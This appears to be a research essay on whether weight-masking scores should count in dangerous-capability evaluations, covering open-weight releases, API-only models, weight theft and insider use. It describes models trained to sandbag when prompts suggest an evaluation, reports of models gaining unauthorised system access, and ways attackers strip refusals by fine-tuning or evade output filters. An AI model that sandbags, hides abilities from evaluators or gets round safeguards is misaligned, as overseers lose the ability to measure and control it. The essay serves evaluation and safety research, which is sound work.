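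Tan and colleagues recovered the hidden ability in all three of their circuit-broken models by storing what the model computes from the password and inserting it into the attention layers. They prove that this has the same effect as putting the password in the prompt. A wrong password in the same format worked as well as the right one, so someone who guessed only the format could have unlocked these models with a prompt. Prompts can therefore recover abilities that are missed by edits that seem stronger.

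Selective sandbagging causes another kind of underestimate. Taylor and colleagues found that training a model on tasks where it didn't sandbag failed to bring out an ability it hid elsewhere. A mask learned on ordinary biology could also fail on hazardous biology, and that wouldn't show that the ability is missing. However, Le and colleagues unlocked hazardous biology with a direction taken from school science, in models whose lock covered both subjects. A direction taken from prompted sandbagging recovered almost nothing from a fine-tuned lock.

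Fine-tuning can also overestimate a hidden ability. One of the sandbagging models in the auditing game gained 13 points on a hacking test when given its password, but about 35 points from fine-tuning on a single demonstration. At least some of the extra gain wasn't hidden by the password lock. A harmless model in the same game also gained ten points on a science test. The password score is thus a good estimate of the hidden ability, but fine-tuning or a mask search can produce a higher score.

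Multiple-choice tests can exaggerate the gain further. Le and colleagues tested grafting on a circuit-broken model released with *The Elicitation Game*, and it seemed to recover 89% of the gap when they looked only at the model's choice of letter. When the model wrote freely, much of its text was incoherent, and the recovery fell to 35%. Evaluators should check that a masked model can write a usable answer before treating its high score as evidence of a dangerous ability.

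All of these models sandbag because researchers told or trained them to. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that a trained lock can be a simple rule about the prompt, while an ability that a model hides for other reasons may depend on context in more complicated ways. Evaluators of a real model won't know how it hides an ability, or whether it hides one at all. They therefore can't correct a masked score by adding a fixed margin, and have no general reason to prefer it to a fine-tuned score. If the two scores differ, the higher one deserves more weight once evaluators have reproduced it on new questions and used a control model to rule out that the method taught the ability.

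## Counting a masked score when the weights are released

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, outsiders can apply a mask too, so the main reason for ignoring a masked score disappears. One skilled person could find a mask and share it for download, so other attackers wouldn't have to repeat the search. A mask for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025, would have about 120 billion entries and take up 15 gigabytes at one bit each. If it switched off only 0.9% of the weights, the share that Łucki and colleagues removed from one unlearned model, it would compress to about 1.1 gigabytes.

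People have already published hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without its refusals, according to Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*. This is evidence that people will publish ways around refusals, but it doesn't show that anyone would publish a mask for making pathogens. Such a mask could still reach the public under a harmless description, such as an upgrade for biology students.

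Developers also can't withdraw weights once they have released them. Once a model is out, "it's impossible to contain access", said Pierre Stock of the French developer Mistral, according to CNA's *Mistral AI publicly releases Large 4, targets cybersecurity users*. A search method that somebody invents next year will work on weights released this year.

### The best score an attacker could get

Attackers can choose among many methods, and masking is only one of them. Let A be everything a realistic attacker could do to the model with a given level of skill, data and computing power, including prompts, tools, fine-tuning, masks and combinations of these. The relevant quantity is C(A), the best score that anything in A can produce. Testing several methods establishes only that

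C(A) ≥ max(best prompted score, best fine-tuned score, best masked score)

as long as each score holds up on new questions and the method behind it is within the attacker's means. Nobody seems to have stated this rule for masks, but it follows from the reasons developers give for fine-tuning open models before release.

A masked score matters only if it beats the best score from other methods, which will usually be the fine-tuned one. Suppose the threshold is 60%. If fine-tuning reaches 66% and masking reaches 63%, the model would cross the threshold without the masked score. If fine-tuning reaches 52% and masking reaches 63%, the model crosses the threshold only because of the masked score. If fine-tuning reaches 52% and masking reaches 48%, the low masked score doesn't show that the model is below the threshold, because a better attack may exist.

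Some method will always remain untried, so in practice a developer has to make a serious attempt with the strongest known methods and leave a margin for what it missed. If fine-tuning has also failed to elicit a capability, a failed mask search adds a little evidence that the capability can't be elicited, but it can't replace fine-tuning.

Evaluators should also test masking and fine-tuning together, since Zhang and colleagues' masks improved models that were already fine-tuned. If the masked model scores lower than the fine-tuned one, an evaluator should try masking the fine-tuned model before concluding that masks are irrelevant.

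### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI came close to applying this rule before it released gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) argue that testing only the released version is a mistake because determined attackers will fine-tune it. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills, the means to collect specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the resources to train a comparable model from scratch. They then played the attacker themselves, using OpenAI's own tools for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successful attempts at tasks.

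The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero while preserving its general abilities. They then trained one version for biology and another for cybersecurity. They gave the biology version a web browser and trained it on public question sets, internal data and laboratory protocols into which another model had inserted errors. They gave the cybersecurity version a terminal and a browser and trained it on 264 hacking puzzles, blocking websites that contained the solutions.

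The comparison models were DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, which are open, and o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its High threshold in both areas. The biology tests used a version of o3 without refusals.

The biology training made a large difference on some tests. On long questions about creating biological threats, the shipped gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat the human expert baseline. The fine-tuned version did worse than experts at finding errors in protocols. It beat o3 by one point on one of the four internal biology tests and did worse on the other three. On external tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it roughly matched o3 on average and beat DeepSeek's model with browsing by about three to five points.

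Cybersecurity training hardly helped. Scores on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In simulated computer networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints. Wallace and colleagues attributed most of the failures to general weaknesses such as bad time management and clumsy use of tools. A mask that uncovered suppressed hacking knowledge would probably not have fixed these weaknesses.

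OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) bases the release decision on whether attackers could fine-tune the model to the High level and whether its release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. The company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even robust fine-tuning had not brought the model to High. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored about as well.

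Despite its title, the study gives only a lower bound on the worst case. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data were limited and their tools simple, and that further training on the hazardous documents OpenAI had filtered out might have made the model more capable. They also tried imitating successful solutions, making repeated attempts and voting among several answers, with little benefit, but they report no experiments with masks. The fine-tuning was thorough, so a mask would have had to perform very well to change the conclusion. A mask that took gpt-oss far past o3 in biology would have changed it, because the comparison with o3 was a large part of the evidence that the model was below High.

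### Cheaper tests of open models

Few evaluators have OpenAI's resources. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, offer a cheaper way to estimate what a model can do without its safeguards. They define its effective dangerous capability as

E = accuracy × compliance

where accuracy is the share of WMDP questions it gets right and compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests it answers. The safety gap is the increase in E when someone removes the safeguards.

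They removed the safeguards from Llama 3 models with between one billion and 405 billion weights. One method was fine-tuning on just 51 harmful requests with compliant answers. The original models typically complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous biology requests, and the altered ones with up to 95%. Accuracy on WMDP-Bio barely changed. It ranged from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest, so the gap in E between the original and altered models grew with size. At 85% accuracy, raising compliance from 5% to 95% would increase E from 0.04 to 0.81.

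The product of accuracy and compliance is a crude measure. A model that guesses on every four-option question and complies with every request gets 0.25, although it can't help anyone build a weapon. The two factors are more useful separately. If the mask raised only compliance, a few dozen fine-tuning examples could probably have done the same. Removing refusals did not raise accuracy in these experiments, so a mask that raised accuracy did something more. The toolkit can measure accuracy separately because it takes the answer letter the model rates most probable, even if the model would have refused to reply.

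*TamperBench* covers more attacks. Its creators ran nine of them on 21 open models with up to eight billion weights. For each pair of model and attack they tried 40 configurations and kept the most harmful result that didn't damage the model too much. If H is the harmfulness of the model's answers on a scale from 0 to 1, U is its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, and U₀ is that score before tampering, the procedure is to

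maximise H, subject to U ≥ 0.9 · U₀

Every model reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 under at least one attack. The models with seven or eight billion weights and no special defences reached between 0.86 and 0.90. The most effective attack on average was fine-tuning on examples that contain jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals). It averaged 0.84, compared with 0.82 for ordinary fine-tuning on harmful examples. But it produced the highest score on only 14 of the 21 models, so an evaluator who relied on it alone would have understated the risk from the other seven. This is good evidence for using the highest score from several methods.

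None of the nine attacks is a weight mask, and H measures whether a model gives harmful answers that sound specific and convincing, not whether it knows enough to build a weapon. The procedure would work just as well if a mask search were added as a tenth attack and a test of dangerous knowledge replaced H. Pruning can also weaken refusals. As a defence, Ying, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Mask2Shield*, train models to refuse even when the neurons most involved in refusing are switched off.

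### Tampering tests in the open releases of 2026

Developers of the big open models released in late 2026 seem to have published much less than OpenAI did. Mistral offered its Large 4 model through an API on October 6 and released the weights on October 29, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk* reports that the company planned to hold the weights back until it had finished security tests. Cybernews' *Mistral Le Chonk AI model tests Europe's AI ambitions* reports that it also planned to let cybersecurity experts and government authorities test a version with fewer safety restrictions. Testing a less restricted version is part of what OpenAI did with gpt-oss, but Mistral doesn't appear to have published its version's scores or said whether anyone fine-tuned or masked it.

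Mistral did publish a refusal rate of 96.6%, by its own account the highest among open models. The Russian-language report *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026) describes this as an average over three tests of harmful requests, while news.at describes it as the share of malicious cyberattack requests the model declined. Either way, the figure measures the model as shipped, and the results from *TamperBench* suggest an attacker could lower it a great deal with modest fine-tuning. Mistral also warns that the safeguards on its API don't come with the weights.

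Meta released Muse Spark Open on October 15. According to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China's AI dominance* (2026), Meta gave the model extra safety training because people can modify open weights, and said the model had passed the company's own release criteria. Seven defences meant to survive tampering mostly failed in *TamperBench*, so Meta would need to show test results before outsiders could put much trust in the extra training.

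Amazon's Ergo, a coding model with 1.1 trillion weights, followed on December 1. Its licence lets users fine-tune, modify and redistribute it, subject to an acceptable use policy, according to Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model*. The launch figures in Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo* cover coding, speed and cost, and Amazon seems to have released no tampering test results with them. Under its safety framework, Amazon applies safeguards when evaluations show that a frontier model has crossed a critical capability threshold, so it matters whether those evaluations included tampering.

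An earlier Amazon evaluation, *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026), reports that outside reviewers considered Nova 2.0 Lite safe to release with its refusals, content filters and continuous monitoring in place. The same argument wouldn't work for Ergo, because someone who runs it on their own machines can leave out the filters and the monitoring.

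An outside evaluator who has a masked score for one of these models may therefore have no published fine-tuned score to compare it with. Producing one is difficult because, on a machine with eight H100 GPUs, the Safety Gap Toolkit can only alter models of up to about 300 billion weights. If the masked score is valid and over the threshold, the evaluator can reasonably count it anyway, since a fine-tuned score could only raise the estimate of C(A).

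### Data and computing power that attackers lack

A developer might object that the evaluator learned the mask from confidential data, or on a computing cluster that no attacker could afford. If the confidential data included the test questions, the score is worthless. Otherwise the evaluator can learn a new mask from public data on a realistic budget. If the score then falls from 65% to 50%, the lower figure is the better estimate of what most attackers could achieve, and the higher one applies only to those who could assemble similar data, such as a state weapons programme.

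Attackers may need less than the objection assumes. Wei, Siegel and Henderson (2025), in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, describe tests on Evo 2, an open model of DNA whose developers had excluded viruses that infect humans from the training data. Fine-tuning on related viruses, without examples of the excluded ones, restored much of the missing ability within 50 steps, in less than an hour on a single GPU. But recovery isn't always so quick. The filtered language models that O'Brien and colleagues built withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on hazardous biology papers.

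Computing power limits who can find a mask much more than who can use one. A search over all of Ergo's weights would need 1.1 trillion scores. At 16 bits each, they would take up 2.2 terabytes, as much as the 16-bit version of the model, which needs 16 GPUs just to run. A search confined to a few layers would need less but would still be beyond most hobbyists. Someone who downloads a finished mask needs only enough hardware to run the model.

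The budget in the definition of A should therefore be that of the best-resourced person likely to share a mask, not that of a typical user. Wallace and colleagues reasoned similarly about data. Some of their biology data took more expertise to assemble than a novice would have, and they considered this helpful for estimating the most a novice could gain. However, an evaluator who applies a threshold for low-resource attackers has to judge who would publish a mask, and there is little evidence to go on. A state programme that found a mask for weapons work, for example, would have strong reasons to keep it secret, and novices would then be unable to use it.

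### Damage to other abilities

Tampering can also severely damage a model's general abilities. When *TamperBench* dropped its limit on damage, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B scored 18% on the general test, down from 59%. A small Qwen model produced no valid answers after Ying and colleagues deleted 10% of the targeted units. A masked model might therefore do well on a biology test and still be useless for a real weapons project.

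The limit in *TamperBench* is sensible, but the 10% figure is arbitrary. Relaxing it to 20% allowed noticeably more harmful results, especially for two of the smaller Qwen models. A general test can also miss damage to a particular skill the attacker needs. It would be better to count the score only if the masked model can also complete a realistic task from start to finish.

Attackers can avoid some of the damage from masking by putting only the hazardous questions to a masked copy and leaving everything else to an unmasked copy that doesn't refuse. This works if the task can be split into separate questions, but less well if every step of a long chain of reasoning requires the hazardous knowledge.

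Fine-tuning also does damage, sometimes more than a targeted edit. Dombrowski and colleagues found that fine-tuned models typically did 10 to 30 percentage points worse than the original model when answering harmless trivia questions. Refusal ablation, which edits the weights so that they can no longer write along the direction associated with refusing, caused almost no such loss. The difference didn't show up in multiple-choice scores. Refusal ablation isn't weight masking, but a small mask might also do little damage. A masked model could then be more useful than a fine-tuned one even if it scores a few points lower on a multiple-choice test, so the evaluator should compare them on the realistic task before dismissing the mask as redundant.

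### Help that other open models already give

A developer may accept that a mask takes its model over the threshold and still argue that the release would change little, because attackers can already download something just as good. This is an argument about marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what already exists. Wallace and colleagues gave it more weight for gpt-oss than OpenAI had in earlier releases, since a developer can do so little about an open model after release. On a single test, the added capability is

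C_new(A) − C_old(A)

where C_new(A) is the best score an attacker could get from the new model and C_old(A) is the best they could get from any open model already available.

The new model and the existing models it is compared with should be tested with the same elicitation effort. OpenAI compared its fine-tuned gpt-oss with open models that it hadn't fine-tuned, which understated what attackers could do with those models. This error favors caution in a release decision because it makes the new model appear to add more risk than it does. Masks can cause the same error. If the new model scores 65% with a mask and the best existing model scores 50% without one, the new model seems to add 15 points. If a similar search for a mask raises the existing model's score to 62%, the difference is only three points.

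The answer also depends on the test. In October 2026, the preview of Mistral Large 4 scored 50 on an index of cybersecurity skills, behind the 56 of MiMo-V2.6-Pro, an open Chinese model, according to *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (Tom's Hardware). But Large 4 led 82% to 79% on one of the index's three tests. Mistral could cite the index as evidence that its release added nothing, and a critic could cite that one test to argue otherwise. Neither comparison measures what the models could do after tampering.

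Relying on marginal risk alone is seriously flawed because small increases add up. If the best open model scores 50% and each of five new releases improves on the last by three points, the fifth reaches 65%, passing a 60% threshold even though no developer added more than three points. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and recommend considering absolute risk as well. Özcan and colleagues likewise object that OpenAI compared gpt-oss against a changing baseline, and did so without outside oversight.

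Marginal risk is therefore a better argument about whether to release a model than about whether it has crossed a threshold. The two questions overlap, though, because OpenAI's High threshold in biology refers to "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, which already depends on what they could do without the model. A developer could use that wording to argue that a masked score doesn't put its model over the threshold, but it would first have to run a comparable mask search on the open models novices already have.

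## Counting a masked score when the model is served only through an API

Suppose a developer keeps a model's weights and sells access through an API. The model scores 35% on a dangerous-capability test as shipped, 38% with the best prompt anyone has found, and 66% with some of its weights masked. The threshold is 60%. No customer can apply the mask, so the developer has a serious argument for ignoring the 66%.

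### The argument from lack of access

API customers control only what they send to the model. Le and colleagues point out that their method of eliciting hidden abilities, which edits activations, needs access to the model's internals, so it can be misused only on open-weight models. Weight masking needs the same access, so its misuse is also limited to those models.

A customer who found a prompt that worked as well as the mask would still have to get past the developer's safeguards. In October 2024, Anthropic described a plan with four layers: access controls for different groups of users, classifiers that check prompts and answers in real time, slower monitoring that examines answers in more detail, and rapid responses to new jailbreaks. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's approach, a developer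 that detects misuse can end the conversation, steer the model towards refusing, or switch the customer to a weaker model.

If layers of protection are independent, the chance of getting past all of them is the product of the chances of getting past each one. A determined customer with a 5% chance of finding a prompt that restores the ability and a 10% chance of getting the answers past the filters would then have a 0.5% chance of doing both. The layers may not be independent, since one jailbreak could defeat both.

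Counting the masked score could also delay a useful model or burden it with safeguards against something no customer can do. Shah and colleagues want evaluators to match the effort of a motivated bad actor and think going further is probably too conservative, though they leave open how much effort is right. If evaluators always count what a mask recovers, developers also gain little by suppressing a dangerous ability.

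The argument depends on several premises:

- No prompt can elicit what the mask elicited.
- No customer can fine-tune the model freely.
- The weights stay secure.
- The model isn't withholding the ability by itself.
- Everyone who uses the model goes through the filters and monitoring.

### Suppressed abilities in closed models

The argument is strongest when the developer has suppressed the ability on purpose. Shah and colleagues use "capability suppression" for any change that makes a model unable to answer certain queries, including unlearning and filtering the training data. Their gold standard is that restoring the ability should take about as many resources as creating it in a model that never had it.

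A mask that restores the ability cheaply shows that the suppression falls short of this standard. But Shah and colleagues also value partial suppression, particularly for closed models behind an API. Suppose K is $1 million and R is $1,000. One attacker can spend the $1,000 on an open model and share the result, but attackers can't use the cheaper method on a closed model if it requires the weights. One of the unlearned models that Che and colleagues attacked reached 66% with tampering but only 28% with the best input attack, so its unlearning was quite good protection behind an API but nearly worthless with open weights.

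The model may still be above the threshold. Shah and colleagues advise testing models whose capabilities haven't been suppressed by mitigations, and a developer that used unlearning will usually have an earlier copy. If that copy scores 70%, the model has crossed the 60% threshold whatever the mask does. The masked score is then evidence of how strong the safeguard is, which the developer can use when judging the remaining risk. The developer gets credit for the suppression at that stage, which also answers the worry about incentives.

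A mask that only stops refusals adds nothing to the helpful-only version's score. Shah and colleagues cite evidence that refusal training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply, and developers already add filters and monitoring because they expect jailbreaks to get around it.

The difficult case is a masked model that outscores every other version the developer has, including the helpful-only one and any copy from before unlearning. Either the mask created the ability, or something the developer didn't intend was hiding it.

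### What a mask predicts about prompts

A masked score may be a warning that customers will eventually find a prompt that does the same thing. The evidence for this is moderate and comes from kinds of tampering other than masking. Che and colleagues trained simple statistical models to predict how well the best input attack would work on each unlearned model. In one comparison using four predictors, the correlation between predicted and actual success rose from 0.77 to 0.83 when the four included tampering results. Squaring these correlations gives the share of variation the predictions explained, which rose from about 59% to about 69%.

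Fine-tuning matched or beat the best input attack on 64 of the 65 unlearned models, but the results for jailbreaks were less clear. On nine models, most trained to refuse harmful requests, Che and colleagues found no reliable correlation between tampering and ordinary input attacks, though tampering did correlate well with a proprietary multi-turn attack. Nine models are too few for a firm conclusion, and they derive from the same Llama model as the unlearned ones.

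Nobody seems to have measured how well learned masks predict prompts, and the strength of the warning depends on how often masks succeed when no such prompt exists. Suppose an evaluator starts with a 5% chance that some prompt would take the model over the threshold. Suppose also that a mask search succeeds on 80% of models for which such a prompt exists and on 40% of those for which it doesn't. After a successful search, the chance is

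(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.4) ≈ 9.5%

The warning nearly doubles the chance but leaves it low. If masks succeeded on only 5% of models without such a prompt, the chance would rise to about 46%.

Searching directly for the prompt is better than relying on an estimate of this kind. Unlike customers, the developer can use gradients, turn off the filters and make as many attempts as it likes. It can also search for prompts that make the unmasked model give the same answers as the masked one. Shah and colleagues recommend giving internal attackers advantages like these to offset the greater effort a real attacker might make.

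Developers are getting better at searches like this. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October 2026 the company met its goal of building an internal method that finds at least as much as all its bug-bounty participants combined. The automated system looks for ways past classifiers that guard against biological weapons. Recovering suppressed knowledge is a different task, but much of the system could be used for both.

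If the search turns up a prompt that scores 62%, the developer should count that score and no longer needs the mask. If a thorough search finds nothing above 40%, the masked score is weak evidence that customers can cross the threshold. The developer should still repeat the search as new attacks appear.

### Fine-tuning services

Some APIs let customers upload examples and use a copy of the model fine-tuned on them. Customers can influence how the weights change, but they never hold the weights and can't choose which ones to switch off.

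Evidence from 2023 to 2025 suggests that this is a real weakness, though services may have improved since. Che and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which fine-tuning on as few as ten examples jailbroke GPT-3.5, a closed OpenAI model. Shah and colleagues note that even training data that looks harmless can remove safeguards, and that screening it may be much harder than screening prompts. A developer can reject suspicious data, mix in examples of safe behaviour, or restrict the training to changes that don't affect refusals. It can also have its own staff run the training and test the result before the customer gets access.

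A masked score is a poor substitute for testing the service itself. Many fine-tuning methods train a small add-on, which changes a weight matrix W by an amount BA, where B and A are much smaller matrices. If the add-on has rank 16, BA is a combination of at most 16 simple patterns. A mask M changes the same matrix by

W ⊙ M − W

which usually has a far higher rank when the masked weights are scattered. The add-on therefore can't copy the mask, though it may restore the ability in another way.

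The evaluator should attack the model through the service, under the same limits on data, training time and screening a customer would face. If this brings the example model to 63%, that score counts toward a misuse threshold. If it reaches only 45%, the 66% from the mask doesn't show that customers could do better. The filters still apply to the fine-tuned copy's answers, but a customer might train the copy to write in a code the filters don't recognise, so the test should include attempts to do this.

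### Theft of the weights

Someone who steals a model's weights can do the same things with them as with weights the developer publishes. The standard early work on preventing such theft is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. According to a summary of the same title by Irregular, a co-author's company, the report identifies 38 ways to attack and estimates which kinds of attacker could carry out each. It also defines five security levels. Level 1 protects against amateurs, level 3 against criminal syndicates or insiders, and level 5 against top-priority operations by the most capable states.

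The strongest of these protections still seem out of reach. In her talk *Security*, Lisa Thiergart estimated that most leading laboratories were finishing level 2 or moving into level 3, and that a few might be starting on level 4. Her estimate is informal and personal, since companies don't publish their levels. The first revision of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* appeared only in May 2026, so level 5 barely has agreed requirements yet.

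Companies acknowledge some of the gap in their policies. In May 2025, Anthropic said its ASL-3 security standard was not meant to stop sophisticated insiders or insiders compromised by a state. Its current policy recommends security roughly at RAND's level 4 for developers whose models could help a well-resourced team create novel biological or chemical weapons. In its own plan for that threshold, Anthropic makes a weaker commitment to protections at least as strong as ASL-3.

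It is reasonable to assume that the weights are secure against ordinary criminals, but doubtful that they are secure against states. A masked score matters most for thresholds about well-resourced teams, which are also the attackers most able to steal the weights and learn their own mask. Anthropic's weapons thresholds require a developer to argue against harm from "theft of model weights" as well as from the use of its products. Under a policy like this, a masked score can be relevant to how well the developer must guard the weights even if it is irrelevant to what customers can do.

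Ignoring the masked score can also make the argument circular. Suppose the developer concludes from the 38% score under prompting that the model isn't dangerous, so it secures the weights only against ordinary criminals. It then dismisses the 66% masked score because it assumes outsiders can't get the weights. But a capable thief could steal them, because the developer ignored the 66% when it chose its security. The developer can set the masked score aside when assessing customer misuse only if its security is strong enough for a model with the masked ability.

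A thief could fine-tune the model as well as mask its weights, so the evaluator should use the higher valid score, as with an open release. A thief would also take the most capable copy available. Shah and colleagues describe a set-up in which the public gets a version without a dangerous ability and vetted users get one with it. If a developer keeps both versions in the same place, the full version determines how much security that place needs, and the public version's masked score is irrelevant to theft.

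The mask and the instructions for finding it both need protection. A later RAND report argues that algorithmic insights are harder to protect than weights because they are spread across many people and places. In a short conversation, an employee could describe which layers to mask and which examples to use. Retired models need protection too, because the risk of theft accumulates. If it is 2% a year, the risk over five years is 1 − 0.98⁵, or almost 10%.

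### When the model withholds the ability

The argument from lack of access holds only if an ability that nobody can reach stays unused, but a sandbagging model could use the ability at any time without a mask.

Le and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model with 1.5 billion weights to answer wrongly whenever the prompt suggested an evaluation. It got 4% of multiple-choice questions right when the prompt contained such a cue and 85% when it didn't. Editing its activations recovered 99% of the difference, but an ordinary user wouldn't have needed the edit, because the ability was available to anyone whose prompt didn't suggest an evaluation. If a mask had revealed that ability, the masked score would have been a better guide to the deployed model than the unmasked score.

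Researchers trained this model to sandbag, and Le and colleagues leave open whether their method would work on sandbagging that arises naturally. Developers take that possibility seriously. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports Anthropic's view that models may recognise tests more often than researchers think. Models might also lower their scores on dangerous-capability tests, either because someone told them to or by their own choice. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but lists as a limitation that these capabilities may be stronger than the company believes.

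Sandbagging has different consequences for different thresholds. For misuse, customers might get the ability, but the filters would still check their requests and the model's answers. For autonomy and loss of control, the concern is what the model itself might do, such as sabotaging a company's research. A filter that looks for pathogens wouldn't catch this, and keeping the weights from customers wouldn't prevent it. Monitoring the model's actions might help, but less so if the developer underestimates what the model can do.

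Whether the mask revealed the ability or created it matters more for a model served only through an API than for one with released weights. An attacker who has the weights and the mask can use the ability in both cases, but a model served without the mask can't use an ability that the mask created. Before counting a masked score toward an autonomy threshold, the evaluator should therefore run the control tests, especially the same mask search on a model known to lack the ability.

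The evaluator also has to rule out explanations other than sandbagging. Refusals are usually visible in the answers, and the developer will know whether it used unlearning. Masks can also improve models that aren't sandbagging, as they did for several fine-tuned models in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. A gap that appears only when the prompt looks like a test is stronger evidence of sandbagging. To look for one, the evaluator can present the same tasks as ordinary test questions and as part of realistic work, and check whether the model does better when nothing suggests a test.

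If the controls suggest that the model already had the ability and there is no plausible innocent explanation, it is sensible to provisionally count the score toward an autonomy threshold. The developer has lost its main reason for trusting the lower score, and asking the model wouldn't settle the question.

### Use inside the developer's company

A model can pose risks before any customer has access to it. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an unreleased system called Model 2. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers used the model heavily to write software and automate engineering. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company had no plans to release it, and quotes Anthropic as less confident in its assessment than before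 because its most concrete tests no longer registered increases in capability. Weight masking can't fix tests that have reached their ceiling, which are a different problem from sandbagging.

In its risk report, Anthropic judges that misaligned models are less likely to cause catastrophic harm through external use than through internal use. It applies its threshold for misaligned AI mainly to systems that AI companies use extensively themselves, because such systems could interfere with the training of their successors or with the evidence about their safety. Lack of public access therefore does not exempt a model from a threshold like this.

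Staff may also be able to change the model. Anthropic recommends that developers who cross its threshold for automated research make a strong argument that even malicious insiders with the most access, including the chief executive, couldn't use the systems to cause a catastrophe. The argument has to account for unrestricted internal tools and "unauthorized modification of models", which covers masking. Anthropic doesn't promise to follow its industry-wide recommendations regardless of what its competitors do, but under this one, a mask applied by an employee is clearly part of the risk that the threshold addresses.

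Filters may also be missing on other routes to the model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons didn't run on contractors' conversations with its models from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic had deliberately run the models without cybersecurity safeguards for an evaluation, and a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. None of these cases involved masks, but they show that a developer who relies on filters has to check every route to the model, including those for contractors, testers and its own staff.

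Outsiders have had few ways to check such claims. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto publication, though it made no redactions. Reviewers who have only a report can judge its reasoning but can't run a mask search.

### Which thresholds a masked score can reach

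When a model is served only through an API, counting its masked score toward a threshold requires an assumption that is false of either the people or the model that the threshold concerns.

| Threshold | Premise that may fail | Evidence needed besides the masked score |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse by ordinary customers | No prompt or fine-tuning service reaches the ability | A prompt or permitted fine-tuning run that crosses the threshold |
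| Misuse by well-resourced teams | The weights stay secure | An assessment of security against those teams |
| Autonomy and loss of control | The model isn't withholding the ability | Control tests, and signs that the model behaves differently under evaluation |
| Automated AI research | The model isn't withholding the ability, or insiders can't alter it | The same control tests, and a review of staff access to the weights |

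In the opening example, the 66% score wouldn't by itself put the model over a threshold for misuse by novices. It could require stronger security if a state might steal the weights. If the test measured the ability to sabotage research, and the controls showed that the model already had that ability, the score would count even if the model never left the company.

If the developer later released the weights, the answer for misuse would change. Partial suppression would lose most of its value, and the developer would need to evaluate the model again as an open-weight model. The relevant score would then be at least 66% if an attacker could learn or download such a mask.

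A safety case for a model served through an API doesn't automatically carry over to a release of its weights. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* that most evaluation practices assume a closed model and miss the risks of open weights. They reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between 2025 and April 2026. Only one was evaluated with all four of the approaches they propose, and most were evaluated with none. A developer that doesn't count a masked score because its model is served only through an API should therefore record the score and the reasons for excluding it, so that anyone who later considers releasing the weights has to address it. If the developer already plans a release, it should count the score from the start.

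## Worked decisions from one masked score

The models and scores in these worked cases are fictional. A model scores 41% as shipped on a dangerous-capability test and 64% with a learned mask, and the threshold is 60%. The test has 400 questions with four options each, and the evaluator used none of the questions to learn or choose the mask.

### Four points over the line

On 400 questions, four points is 16 correct answers. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from all the questions it might have contained. For a score s on n questions marked right or wrong, the standard error is then

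√(s(1 − s) / n)

which is 2.4 points here. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 59.3% to 68.7%. Three more correct answers would have put the whole interval above 60%. To put it wholly below 60%, the model would have had to score 55% or less.

At a score of 64%, the decision therefore depends on who has the burden of proof. An evaluator who must show that the model has crossed the threshold narrowly fails, and a developer who must show that it hasn't fails by a wide margin. The EU Code of Practice favours the stricter reading, since it requires developers to apply a safety margin that allows for under-elicitation, among other things. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, gives an example that also uses a 60% line. A score below the line is strong evidence that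 a model lacks the ability, while a score above it is only some evidence that the model has it and calls for further testing.

The evaluator can narrow the interval by asking more questions. About 550 would be enough if the score stayed at 64%. Asking each question several times also helps, because it averages out the randomness in the model's answers. In one of Miller's examples, where question difficulty is evenly spread, four answers per question halve the variance. The same reduction here would give an interval of 60.7% to 67.3%.

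The interval is too narrow if the questions come in related groups. Suppose the test has four questions on each of 100 laboratory procedures, and the model gets either all four right or all four wrong. The test then gives only 100 independent results, so the interval widens to 54.6–73.4%. On one real reading test, Miller found that allowing for groups tripled the standard error.

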